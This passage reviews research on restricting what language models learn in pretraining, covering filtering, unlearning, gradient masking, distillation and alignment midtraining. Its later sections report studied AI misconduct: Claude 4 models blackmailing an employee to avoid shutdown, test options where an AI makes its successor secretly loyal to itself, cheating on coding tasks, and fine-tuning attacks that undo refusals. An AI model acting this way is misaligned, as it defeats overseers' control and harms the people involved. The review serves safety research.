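Slowdowns can be converted to model size because, under the usual recipe of about 20 tokens per parameter, compute grows with the square of the number of parameters. A 30-fold slowdown means that the 1.8-billion-parameter model predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters. A 7,000-fold slowdown corresponds to an unfiltered model with about 20 million parameters. This is smaller than any model in the series, so the 7,000 figure seems to depend on extending the trend beyond the measurements. The exact factor is therefore less reliable than the broader finding that token removal was far more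 effective than document filtering.

The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. The models with token filtering often answered common health questions with nonsense, such as that bone cysts are "a type of bacteria". Token filtering slightly lowered scores on biology questions and had no visible effect on other subjects.

Rathi and Radford also fine-tuned the models on medical text until they matched the unfiltered model. For the largest models, recovery after token removal took 13 times as many tokens as recovery after a leading unlearning method. The figure was 3 times for loss masking and 1.5 times for document filtering. Document filtering had a much larger advantage over unlearning in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two projects used different subjects, unlearning methods and measures of recovery. Filtering set larger models further back, but undoing it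 took a smaller share of their pretraining compute.

When the team randomly flipped some of the labels, even a small increase in errors made filtering noticeably less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by removing many more tokens, but in the team's experiments this also worsened performance on everything else. Other researchers have tried to make training itself more tolerant of wrong labels.

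### Does ignorance hinder refusal training?

A filtered model that has never read about a dangerous subject may be bad at recognising questions about it. Asked for help with a dangerous experiment, it may give confident nonsense when the developer would prefer a clear refusal. Research on toxic language provides some evidence for this concern. Rathi and Radford report that Longpre and colleagues (2024) and Li and colleagues (2025) both found that models with less toxic text in their pretraining were harder to train to respond correctly to toxic prompts.

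*Deep Ignorance* reports a related problem in two 1.7-billion-parameter models from *Safety Pretraining*, one of them trained on data without toxic and harmful text. When an attacker put examples of harmful answers in the prompt, the filtered model's average score for harmful compliance was 0.85, versus 0.67 for the unfiltered one. Filtering made almost no difference to how well fine-tuning attacks worked.

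The team explains why filtering worked for biology but not here by distinguishing knowledge from propensities, or tendencies to behave in a certain way. Knowledge is precise and comes from a small part of the corpus, so removing that part can leave a gap in what the model knows. A model needs no special facts to be rude or to go along with a harmful request, and it can pick up these propensities from almost anywhere. Having seen examples labelled as bad may even help it avoid such behaviour reliably. The team presents this as speculation, but it fits the evidence from conditional training.

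Rathi and Radford tested whether filtering medical content from pretraining makes it harder to teach a model to refuse medical questions. They took their largest models, already trained to chat, and taught them to refuse medical questions while answering ordinary requests. Models trained with token removal refused new medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without a notable rise in other refusals. The model trained with loss masking refused slightly fewer medical questions than the unfiltered one.

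The model trained on document-filtered data refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones, so it had not learned to tell them apart. The study therefore contradicts the claim that ignorance always hinders refusal training, but it doesn't show that every kind of filter avoids the problem. A developer who filters whole documents, as both *Deep Ignorance* and Anthropic did, still has reason to worry. Neither project tested refusal training on its filtered models.

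Rathi and Radford think refusal was easy to train after token removal because the model only had to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. Toxic language is different because it mostly uses ordinary words in a hostile way. Their explanation also implies a limit, which a further test confirmed. The filtered models could tell medicine from other subjects almost as well as the unfiltered model, but were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer could train such a model to refuse all questions about the missing subject, but would struggle to make it refuse only the dangerous ones.

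### Restoring the missing subject for some users

A vaccine company needs the same biology that a developer might want to keep from the public. If the developer removes that biology from the pretraining data of its only base model, the vaccine company loses a useful product. The developer could instead train two base models from scratch, one with that data and one without it, but it would then pay for two pretraining runs.

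Rathi and Radford suggest that a developer train one filtered base model for general release, then continue training a copy on the missing material and offer that version only to trusted users. They found that most of the effect of filtering comes early in training, and expect that a developer could restore the subject fairly efficiently. In the running example, this would cost 100 units plus the extra training, instead of 200.

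Removing a subject and later restoring it only makes sense if restoring it is much cheaper for the developer than for an attacker. The developer has some advantages because it already owns the removed documents and the computers to train on them. But if brief training could fully restore the subject, an attacker with similar documents could do the same to an open-weight model. The approach is safer when the developer keeps the weights of both versions private and controls who can fine-tune them.

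## 2024–2025: One run with a removable part, or a cheaper copy

Unlearning is the cheapest way to keep knowledge of a subject out of a model, because it starts from a finished model and needs very little labelled text. If it removed knowledge as thoroughly as filtering the pretraining data does, developers would not need to change pretraining.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tried three common unlearning methods. Gradient difference trains a model to predict the forget set badly and the retain set well. Maximising entropy (MaxEnt) trains it to spread its predictions evenly over all tokens when it reads forget text. Representation misdirection (RMU) pushes the network's internal activity on forget text in a random direction. At their best settings, these methods hid the unwanted ability almost completely, but a short fine-tuning run on the forget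 set brought it back.

### Matching a model that never saw the data

The methods might simply be too crude, so Lee and colleagues also tested an ideal case. They trained a model with 100 million parameters on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, with Korean as the forget set. They trained another, called the oracle, on the English alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's predictions in both languages by minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

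D = Σ_x p(x) × log(p(x) / q(x))

Here p(x) is the probability the oracle gives to x as the next token, and q(x) is the probability the copying model gives it. D is zero only if p and q are identical, and it fell close to zero in training. The bilingual model's outputs then showed no more knowledge of Korean than the oracle's.

The team then fine-tuned both models on Korean for 500 steps, at several learning rates, and compared each model's fastest recovery. The bilingual model relearned Korean far faster than the oracle. Another model that had copied the oracle in the same way, but from random weights, relearned about as slowly as the oracle. The result was the same in arithmetic, where the models were supposed to keep addition and subtraction and lose multiplication and division.

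The copies gave the same answers, so the difference must be in their weights. The bilingual model had apparently kept most of what it needed for Korean and learned not to use it. Developers can't confirm that knowledge is gone by asking the model questions, and better unlearning targets won't fix the problem if training changes only the outputs. Developers could instead store the knowledge in a known part of the network and delete that part, or copy the wanted behaviour into fresh weights.

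### Gradient routing

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed a way to control where a network stores what it learns. In ordinary training, software works backwards from each prediction error and computes a gradient for every weight, which indicates how to change that weight to reduce the error. Gradient routing blocks or scales some of these gradients depending on the text. For a layer with output a, the basic operation is

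x = m × a + (1 − m) × stop(a)

The function stop(a) has the same value as a but lets no gradient through, so the layer outputs a whatever the mask m is, and the prediction doesn't change. Training proceeds as usual if m is 1, but no gradient flows back through that output if m is 0.

To remove knowledge, Cloud and colleagues add extra neurons to some layers and train the network from scratch. On chosen tokens in the forget set, they reduce the learning rate of the original neurons in those layers, sometimes below zero, so that the extra neurons do most of the learning. After training, they delete the extra neurons and fine-tune briefly on the retain set to repair the damage.

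They tested this on a 28-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories. The forget set was every story that mentioned a forest, tree or woodland, about a fifth of the data. When all these stories were labeled, filtering resisted retraining best, and routing did only about as well as RMU once the team corrected for its general loss of ability. When some labels were missing, routing removed more than filtering did. Routing also made the model worse at the other stories, and the loss grew as more text was routed.

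A larger test used a model with 0.7 billion parameters and routed only 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "genome", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting these neurons harmed predictions of general web text more than predictions of biology papers. After 32 steps of repair on web text and some retraining on two biology documents, the loss was 0.18 above its original level on biology and 0.03 above it on web text. The model had lost some of its knowledge of biology, but retraining on two documents is a very weak attempt to recover it.

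### Selective gradient masking

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, December 2025), by a team mostly at Anthropic, introduced an intermediate version of the idea called selective gradient masking. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) later built on this version and scaled the idea up. Selective gradient masking reserves a few attention heads (which move information between tokens) and a few neurons in every layer for the forget set. Training then follows a different rule for each type of text.

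| Text | What makes the prediction | What learns from it |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled forget | The whole network | Only the reserved part |
| Labelled retain | The network with the reserved part set to zero | Only the rest |
| Unlabelled | The whole network | The whole network |

When the model trains on a sentence about mitochondria from an article labelled as biology, the whole network predicts the sentence and the software computes every gradient as usual. It then sets the gradients outside the reserved part to zero before updating the weights. Cloud's earlier method blocked gradients at the layers' outputs, which disturbed the signal to earlier layers and still let text marked for forgetting change some weights outside the reserved part.

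The network trains on retain text without the reserved part, so deleting that part at the end does less damage. The developer deletes it by setting all the reserved weights to zero.

### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

Shilov and colleagues trained models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia (3.7 billion tokens). Wikipedia's own topic classifier labelled 3.7 per cent of the tokens as biology. In each layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons for biology. For comparison, they also trained models on filtered data. A weak filter removed the biology articles, and a strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

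The table shows the compute penalty, which is how much less compute an ordinary model would have needed to reach the same loss, as a percentage of its full training compute. A high penalty is desirable on biology but undesirable on everything else. The last column gives the number of biology tokens needed to bring performance on biology back to the ordinary model's level.

| Method | Biology | Related sciences | General knowledge | Tokens to relearn biology |
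|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95 | 7 | −10 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 96 | 67 | −15 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 99 | 38 | 5 | 92 million |
| RMU unlearning | Not given | Not given | Not given | 13 million |

The paper gives the penalty on general knowledge as 5 per cent in some places and 6 per cent in others. The gap between masking and filtering is larger than either figure, because all runs used the same compute and the filtered models trained on more text about other subjects in place of biology.

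Masking was as hard to undo as strict filtering, and undoing it took seven times as many tokens as undoing RMU. The corpus contained about 137 million biology tokens, so an attacker would need text equal to roughly two-thirds of them to undo masking, and a tenth to undo RMU. As with filtering, the text is harder to get than the computing power. The attack on the masked model took 350 steps, less than 4 per cent of the 9,689 in its original training.

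The masked model was slightly weaker overall, which might have slowed its relearning. To check, Shilov and colleagues repeated the attack on filtered models whose training they had stopped early, when their general knowledge was about the same as the masked model's. The masked model relearned faster than the weakly filtered model at first, then the two converged. Some of its biology knowledge had therefore been easy to recover, but most had not.

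### Why missed documents do less harm

If a filter misses a biology article, the whole model learns from it. Selective gradient masking treats a missed article as unlabelled text, so the article can still change every weight, but most of what the model learns from it ends up in the reserved part.

Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. The reserved part learns features that help predict biology when the network trains on the labelled articles. Those features also activate on unlabelled biology articles and reduce the prediction error, so the rest of the network has less to learn from them. In one experiment, the team routed only the token for "California" to a single dimension of the network's internal activity, but tokens such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento" also became associated with that dimension.

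Shilov and colleagues measured absorption in a model with 64 million parameters that read children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forget set. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, without labels. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had read only 965,000 Spanish tokens. They call the ratio leakage:

965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.007

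Leakage under filtering is 1 by the same definition. Leakage in this model stayed at or below 0.02 with up to 40 per cent of the Spanish unlabelled. It was higher in smaller models, down to 8 million parameters, which suggests that absorption improves with size.

The unlabelled Spanish stories were a random sample, so they closely resembled the labelled ones. A real classifier makes systematic mistakes, and the reserved features might not respond to the kinds of document it misses, such as lecture notes. The Wikipedia test is more realistic because articles on medicine contain biology that the topic labels don't mark. In that test, masking removed more biology knowledge than either filter did, while preserving more knowledge of related sciences than the strict filter.

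Absorption may also work for behaviour. Cloud and colleagues trained an agent to move around a small grid containing a diamond, which it should reach, and a ghost, which it should avoid. The training software could detect which one the agent had reached in only some episodes. The team routed learning from those episodes to separate diamond and ghost modules, then used only the diamond module. With 5 per cent of squares labelled, this worked about as well as other methods with six times as many labels. The task is much simpler than learning the preferences that Korbak and colleagues built into pretraining, but the result suggests that a removable part could hold an unwanted habit as well as unwanted facts.

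### Can one run supply both models?

With selective gradient masking, a developer could serve both the public and the vaccine company that needs advanced biology with one run of 100 units, instead of two runs totalling 200. It would keep the complete model for the company and delete the reserved part from the public copy. The method doesn't work on an existing base model, but the developer can apply it to its next planned run. All its products can still share the resulting model, but they all inherit the 5 or 6 per cent penalty on general knowledge.

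This only works if the complete model is good at biology, and it wasn't in the setup that gave the best results after deletion. Before deletion, its compute penalty on biology was 85 per cent, meaning an ordinary model would have reached the same level with 15 per cent of the compute, so the vaccine company would be better off with an ordinary base model. Training on the labelled biology articles could change only one attention head and 64 neurons per layer, which was evidently too little.

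Shilov and colleagues got a better complete model by reserving 256 neurons per layer and letting biology text also change the embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens) and the neurons' output weights. This lowered the penalty on biology before deletion to 30 per cent and roughly eliminated the penalty on general knowledge. But after deletion, the restricted model still knew as much biology as an ordinary model learns with 12 per cent of the compute (a penalty of 88 per cent), compared with 5 per cent for the weak filter (a penalty of 95 per cent). At this scale, the developer has to compromise on either the complete model or the restricted one.

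### Larger tests in 2026

Roland and colleagues, at the company AE Studio working with Anthropic, largely avoided this compromise. Their method is called gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM. Each layer has a full-size core and one small module per restricted subject, and its output is

h_out = E_core(h_in) + Σ_i m_i × E_i(h_in)

E_i is the module for subject i, and m_i is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. When the network trains on virology text, the virology module always learns, while the core learns only some of the time, with a probability of one half in the main experiment. Updating the core lets it support the module, but the core may also absorb some virology. On general text, training occasionally switches on a random module so that the core learns to work both with and without modules.

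In the main experiment, models with 800 million parameters trained on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code. One GRAM run produced five versions, one without any of the subjects and four with one each. They closely matched five separately filtered models, both on the subjects they were meant to keep and those they were meant to lose. In the running example, the single run takes 100 units, compared with 500 for five filtered runs. The modules also worked together, so the same run can supply all 16 combinations of the four subjects.

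A simpler method did about as well as GRAM in the basic test. The team trained one base model on filtered data, froze it, and trained a small add-on called a LoRA adapter for each missing subject. This is close to Rathi and Radford's suggestion of restoring a subject for trusted users, and it needs no changes to how pretraining works. GRAM did better when the team switched on several subjects at once, because the adapters interfered with one another.

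GRAM also did better than filtering or adapters when half the training data had no labels. With GRAM, the model meant to lack a subject predicted it as well as an ordinary model does after 60 per cent of its training, compared with 85 per cent for filtering or adapters. Even GRAM therefore left a lot of the subject in the model. For a developer with good labels and few combinations to serve, a filtered base model with adapters looks more practical, though Roland and colleagues warn that adapters may lack the capacity to learn from much larger amounts of specialised text.

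They repeated the comparison at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. GRAM and the adapters stayed close to filtering at every size, and larger models fell further behind ordinary models of the same size on the removed subjects. But Roland and colleagues say the larger models were still better at those subjects than the smaller ones in absolute terms, which is what matters to someone who wants to misuse a model.

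The largest of these runs was small. Training a 5-billion-parameter model at 20 tokens per parameter takes about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, around 350 times less than the larger Olmo 3. The team trained only one model per method at each of the two largest sizes. GRAM's score on retained virology at 5 billion parameters did not fit the trend, which the team attributes to GRAM's settings. Their attack used about half a million tokens per subject, while the longest attack in *Deep Ignorance* used 305 million. They also measured only prediction loss.

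The team has not yet shown how to turn such a base model into an assistant. Post-training changes the weights again, which might give the core some of the module's knowledge or make it depend on a module that most customers won't have. Anthropic had not used GRAM in its production models when Roland and colleagues published their results in July 2026.

### Suppress, add noise, distil

A developer that already has an ordinary base model can instead train a new model to copy only the behaviour it wants. Lee and colleagues began with the full version of this method, in which they applied unlearning to a model and then trained a new model from random weights to reproduce its outputs. The new model relearned the forget set much more slowly than the unlearned model, in some cases about as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The copy is trained only on the unlearned model's outputs, so it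 has little chance to pick up knowledge that no longer affects them.

Training a full copy takes a lot of compute, so the team developed a cheaper version called UNDO, for Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs. It starts by suppressing the unwanted ability with ordinary unlearning. It then damages a copy of the suppressed model:

θ_perturbed = (1 − α) × θ_suppressed + α × β × N

θ stands for the model's weights and N for random values like those at the start of training. The mixing coefficient α runs from 0 to 1, and β sets the strength of the noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, each weight shrinks to 40 per cent of its value and receives noise at 6 per cent of the usual starting scale. With α and β both at 1, nothing of the old model remains. Finally, the damaged copy learns to reproduce the suppressed model's outputs until it recovers at least 95 per cent of its performance on the retain set, or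 has gone through the pretraining data once.

More damage makes the removal more robust but the repair longer. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the robustness of retraining on perfectly filtered data with 60 to 80 per cent of the compute. Only the unlearning step uses labels, so UNDO needed them for just 0.01 per cent of the pretraining data. Distillation can use unlabelled text because the suppressed model will give uninformative predictions on the forbidden subject.

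The saving in compute may be smaller than the saving in training steps, which is what Lee and colleagues counted. In distillation the suppressed model also has to process the text, which adds about 2 FLOP per parameter per token to the usual 6. If both models are the same size and each step covers the same amount of text, 60 to 80 per cent of the steps takes about 80 to 107 per cent of the FLOP. The saving in labels doesn't depend on this calculation, and it may matter more than the saving in compute when a subject is hard to label.

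These results come from the 100-million-parameter language models and the arithmetic task. Half of the language data was Korean, which is much easier to separate from English than dangerous biology is from medicine. In a more realistic test, Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma 2, an open Google model with 2 billion parameters, to remove the dangerous biology and cybersecurity knowledge that WMDP tests. UNDO slowed relearning, but the model's score on MMLU, the broad knowledge test, fell by 4.88 per cent, and other methods offered a similar tradeoff. They suspect they repaired the model too little, because they distilled it on text equal to 0.015 per cent of its original pretraining corpus.

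UNDO makes the most economic sense for a developer that already plans to distil its model. Companies often distil a large model into a smaller one that is cheaper to run. Applying unlearning to the large model first adds only a short fine-tuning run and the loss of any general ability that run damages. The large model still contains the suppressed knowledge, so the developer has to keep its weights private. A customer who needs the missing subject would need a second distilled model. The small model also has to start from random or heavily damaged weights. If the developer makes it by trimming the large one, it may inherit the hidden knowledge, as the bilingual model kept its Korean.

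## 2025–2026: Making the change late in training

Removable modules and distilled copies withhold knowledge from a model. To change how a model behaves, a developer can try the simpler method of training the base model as usual for most of the run and changing only the text near the end. Whether this works depends on how early in training the new text has to appear. The project that later timing studies built on changed the text from the beginning.

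### Rewritten text, refusals and warnings

*Safety Pretraining*, by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere, kept harmful subjects in the corpus but changed how the text presented them. The team scored web text for harmfulness from 0 to 5. For passages that scored 1 to 3, an 8-billion-parameter language model then wrote new versions in an educational style. One original page was a caption for a postcard of a 1920 lynching, followed by an empty comment section. In the new version, a child asks about the picture and a parent explains what lynchings were.

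The team turned passages that scored 4 or 5 into dialogues in which an assistant declines a harmful request and says why. It also turned the dialogues into short articles on the ethics of each case. In harmful text, it inserted a warning token at about 5 per cent of positions. This method resembles conditional training, except that it marks only harmful text.

The models had 1.7 billion parameters, and all of them received the same post-training, which included examples of refusals. Afterward they all refused almost every harmful request in the tests, whatever their pretraining. The team then fine-tuned them on school mathematics problems, which have nothing to do with safety, and this undid much of the refusal training in some of the models.

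| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded after mathematics fine-tuning, % |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8 |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8 |
| Adding rewritten text | 33.6 |
| Adding refusals | 25.1 |
| Adding moral lessons | 20.0 |
| Adding warning tokens | 8.4 |

The benefit of changing pretraining was therefore durability, as in the experiments with conditional training. Training on only the safest text made the model slightly worse than training on unfiltered web text. The team's explanation is that a model trained without harmful text has not learned how to respond to it.

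The team also tried introducing the warning token only in post-training, after standard pretraining, and about 30 per cent of harmful requests then succeeded. Comparing that figure with 8.4 per cent overstates the value of early warnings, because the model that scored 8.4 per cent also had the rewritten text, refusals and moral lessons. The drop from 20.0 to 8.4 per cent is a better estimate of what the token added.

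Preparing this data took a lot of compute relative to training the small model. One of the team's two scorers had 7 billion parameters. If it read all 600 billion tokens once, it used about 1.4 times as much compute as training did. Writing 100 billion tokens of new text took at least another quarter of the training compute. For the larger Olmo 3, the same scorer would add about 7 per cent to the training compute.

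### Starting after a fifth or three-fifths of the run

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, several of the same researchers then varied when these interventions began. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens and introduced the rewritten text, refusals and warnings at the beginning, after 20 per cent of the tokens or after 60 per cent. Until that point each model trained only on safe text, and a fourth did so throughout.

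The best starting point depended on how the model generated its answers. Ordinary sampling picks the next token at random from the most likely few, in this case ten. SafeBeam instead uses the warning token. It develops several continuations at once, discards the half with the highest chance of producing a warning next, and keeps the most likely of the remaining continuations.

| Test | Best start with ordinary sampling | Best start with SafeBeam |
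|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20 or 60% | 0% |
| After post-training | Middle of the run | 0% |
| After mathematics fine-tuning | About 20% | 0% |
| Optimised hostile suffixes | Little difference | 20 or 60% |

A plausible explanation for the SafeBeam result is that the method needs a reliable estimate of when a warning is due, and a model that sees the token from the start has more practice at estimating this. A simple classifier trained on the network's internal activity separated safe from harmful text best in the models with early warnings. But with the ten candidates used in these tests, SafeBeam needs at least ten times the usual compute for each answer, an alignment tax of 900 per cent or more.

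For ordinary sampling, the researchers hypothesize that a model may learn safety lessons more deeply once its language ability is stable. The models that started on the safety text later were also trained on less of it, so timing and quantity changed together. The researchers respond that quantity alone is an unlikely explanation, because safety did not rise steadily with the amount of safety text.

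Training only on safe text again did badly, producing the least safe base model under ordinary sampling. It didn't improve general ability either. Average scores on seven benchmarks were 37.2 per cent with a start at 0, 36.7 at 20, 35.6 at 60 and 36.1 with safe text alone. Most of the gap between the first and last figures comes from a trivia test, where the score fell from 12.7 to 6.0.

If the change started 60 per cent of the way through a training run, a developer would still have to repeat the remaining 40 per cent for each new version. These models had also been trained only on safe text up to that point, so the experiment doesn't test branching from an ordinary base model, which is what a developer with several products would have.

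### Text about AI

Tice and colleagues did test such a branch, with a different kind of text. The web contains many descriptions of AI systems that deceive people or resist control, in both fiction and safety research. They worried that a model could learn from these descriptions how an AI behaves, then act the same way when a developer tells it that it is an AI assistant. They call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

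They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. For one model, they filtered out most text about AI, along with negative portrayals of other intelligent non-humans, using a list of terms that flagged 9.3 per cent of the pretraining documents. For two others, they kept the web text unfiltered and added synthetic documents, about 1 per cent of all tokens, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice. The AI acts well in one set of documents and badly in the other.

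The test has 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. One question asks the model to design its successor. The model can either give the new system the developers' goals or make it secretly loyal to the current model's own. The bad option always offers something useful to an AI with goals of its own, such as resources or protection from shutdown.

The team wrote synthetic documents for the scenarios in 2,671 questions drawn from articles and similar sources, but not for those in the other 1,503, which came from a textbook on AI safety. The table shows how often each base model chose the bad action.

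| Text about AI in training | Article questions, % | Textbook questions, % |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 | 40 |
| Mostly filtered out | 31 | 22 |
| Extra documents about bad behaviour | 51 | 40 |
| Extra documents about good behaviour | 9 | 6 |

The ordinary model only weakly preferred the good action, since guessing would score 50 per cent. Filtering strengthened this preference, but adding good examples strengthened it much more. The effect was smaller on the textbook questions than on the article questions, but it matters more because it can't come from memorising documents about those exact scenarios.

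The test still closely resembles the added text, since both concern an AI choosing between two actions in a safety dilemma. When the team used fictional stories with admirable AI characters instead, the results were much weaker. This may be partly because many of the tokens in a story are about plot and scenery. The models may also have been too small to apply a lesson from an adventure story to a question about shutdown.

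### After post-training, and at the last minute

Tice and colleagues gave their main models the same post-training, using supervised examples and preference comparisons. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the bad action 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the model with good examples.

Less intuitively, the model trained on extra documents about bad behaviour did better after post-training than the ordinary one. Perhaps those documents helped it recognise the behaviour that post-training was meant to discourage. This explanation also fits the poor results from safe-only text.

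Tice and colleagues then varied when they introduced the good examples. One model read about 5.5 billion tokens of them, spread over the full run. Another, an ordinary finished base model, received 1 billion tokens of continued pretraining, half of it good examples and half data repeated from midtraining. After post-training, the first model chose the bad action 13.2 per cent of the time and the second 15.2 per cent. The late start did roughly as well with about an eleventh as many tokens of good examples, but the team trained only one model per condition, so the 2-point gap is too small to rank the methods.

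Both approaches reduced general ability. Across seven benchmarks, the ordinary model averaged 49 per cent, the full-run version 45 and the continued version 47. On ARC Easy, a set of simple science questions, the ordinary model scored 85, the full-run version 74 and the continued version 83. On MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, the scores were 53, 51 and 47 respectively. Each model was trained only once, so some of these differences may be chance.

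The good examples did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, starts to behave badly in general. This is a serious gap because a developer would want a good starting character precisely for cases where later training goes wrong.

### Four versions for the price of one and a bit

Tice and colleagues report about 20,000 hours on H100 chips for each full run of 550 billion tokens. If cost follows the number of tokens, repeating midtraining takes

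20,000 × 50 / 550 ≈ 1,800 hours

and adding 1 billion tokens takes about 36. In the running example, that is about 9 units for a new midtraining stage and 0.2 for the continued pretraining.

| Plan for four versions of the base model | H100-hours |
|---|---|
| Four full runs | 80,000 |
| One full run and three more midtraining stages | 25,500 |
| One full run and three additions of 1 billion tokens | 20,100 |

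These figures are a little low for the branches. In midtraining, the team lengthened the text the model reads at once from 2,048 tokens to 16,384, so each token can attend to up to eight times as many earlier tokens. For a typical model of this size, with 32 layers and a width of 4,096, this raises the compute per token by about a quarter. Repeating midtraining would then take about 2,200 hours instead of 1,800, and more if the longer text also makes the chips run less efficiently. Three branches would still take far fewer hours than three new runs.

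The branch takes so little compute that other steps become significant by comparison. Supervised fine-tuning used about 4 billion tokens, or about 145 hours by the same rule, four times the 36 hours of continued pretraining. If a 32-billion-parameter model wrote the half-billion synthetic tokens, generating them took about three-quarters as much compute as training on the full billion.

A developer can reduce the training cost further by freezing the original weights. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) used LoRA adapters to train a finished 8-billion-parameter Llama model on synthetic documents meant to encourage compassion.

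Branching works for adding text but not for filtering it, so the filtered model in these experiments needed its own full run. That model also chose the bad action more often than the model trained with good examples, so filtering is a poor use of a developer's 100 units if the aim is good behaviour on these questions.

It is less clear whether behaviour on these questions is a good aim. Picking one of two described actions is much easier than resisting temptation during a long task with tools. The models were too weak for such tasks, and their post-training didn't include large-scale reinforcement learning, which is now a good part of frontier training.

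### OpenAI's reasoning model

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* described a test of the same documents under more realistic conditions. The company used three copies of a base model about the size of o4-mini, one of its 2025 reasoning models. It trained one copy on 340 million tokens of text about well-behaved AI and another on the same amount about badly behaved AI, and gave the third no such training. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning questions.

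On the two-option questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, though with smaller gaps than in the original study. That order did not hold in the chat tests. On five of the seven, the model with good documents and the model with bad documents scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the model with neither. On one of the other two, a test of concern for human well-being, the model with bad documents did better.

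OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents made alignment a more prominent subject for the model, and that this mattered more than which choice the AI made in them. That would also explain the odd result for the bad examples in the smaller models. On tests where the model acts as an agent, including coding tasks it can pass only by cheating, average results did not differ significantly among the three.

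This result answers fairly directly the question that the 6.9-billion-parameter models left open, and the answer is discouraging, though not final. The reinforcement learning contained no safety training, so nothing in it would have reinforced the good examples. OpenAI also used only one kind of document, did not mix it with ordinary text, and calls the experiments preliminary. It says the effect might last better if the documents were inserted earlier, but that developers are more likely to adopt a midtraining change because it is easier to test safely.

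### Documents about Claude's character

Anthropic has had better results with documents about what its own model should be like. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour the company wants from its Claude models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic generates documents that discuss the constitution and stories about AI characters who live up to it, then trains a base model on both before the usual post-training.

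The work began with a failure in Claude 4, an earlier generation of Claude. In one fictional test, a model with access to company email learns that an employee is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Claude 4 models sometimes threatened to expose him. Anthropic's safety training then consisted mostly of conversations without tools. Kutasov and colleagues think that in this unfamiliar situation the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about AI characters in dramatic stories. In a related test, the model behaved worse when the scenario called the AI something other than Claude.

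Training on a large set of constitutional documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. The stories did not involve blackmail, and many were about ordinary difficult conversations. The model also learned the constitution's content better from documents than from question-and-answer transcripts with the same information. This fits the idea that a model learns facts most easily in the form in which it learned most of its other facts.

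Reinforcement learning did not erase the improvement. The apparent conflict with OpenAI's result may come from differences in the reinforcement learning or the documents. Anthropic's persistence test used tasks that reward harmless behaviour, while OpenAI's used mathematics and code. Anthropic's documents explained a character and its reasons, while OpenAI's showed AI systems making choices in invented dilemmas. The two studies don't establish which difference mattered more. If a good character survives only when later training supports it, it would be a weaker property than developers hope for.

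Post-training alone also greatly reduced misbehaviour. In a separate experiment, Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on 3 million tokens of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice. Averaged over three tests that tempt a model to misbehave, the rate of bad behaviour fell from 22 per cent to about 1 per cent. Training on ten times as many tokens of transcripts in which an AI simply declines temptations reduced the rate only to 15 per cent. The team says documents and conversations work best together.

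Anthropic has applied these methods to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. Other parts of its safety training changed in the same period, so the better behaviour of those models doesn't show exactly how much the documents contribute. Anthropic also doesn't claim that the documents would stop a model from learning to cheat on training tasks that reward it.

### Conflicting examples and missing rules

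Teaching a character early is attractive because it might fill the gaps in later training. Baines, Bostock and colleagues tested this in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), using an invented world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. They trained some models on documents about dispatchers who follow a seven-clause charter based on fairness, and others on documents about dispatchers who choose the cheapest crew. The largest model had 110 billion parameters, and the documents and accompanying general text totaled up to 1 billion tokens.

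The team then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 examples in which both motives lead to the same crew. Real post-training often has this problem, since good behaviour on the examples is compatible with more than one motive. On new cases where the motives conflict, the largest model usually acted on the motive described in the documents it had been trained on. It followed the charter 90 per cent of the time after training on documents about the charter, and chose the cheapest crew 92 per cent of the time after training on documents about the cheapest crew.

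Midtraining established charter-following only weakly. When the team replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples with cases that favoured the cheapest crew, charter-following fell from 90 to 13 per cent, even after 190 million tokens of midtraining. More midtraining did not reliably prevent the drop. In conversation, the model's answers still showed knowledge of the charter and stated a preference for following rules over making money, so a developer who only interviewed it would have missed the change.

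In another experiment, the team left two of the seven clauses out of the fine-tuning examples. A model trained on documents about the whole charter followed those two clauses 53 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent for one trained on unrelated text. For a 27-billion-parameter model, the figures were 37 and 26 per cent. The gain shrank further when the team removed worked examples of the two clauses from the documents and left only descriptions. This weakens the case for using descriptions to teach good conduct in situations that no one can demonstrate.

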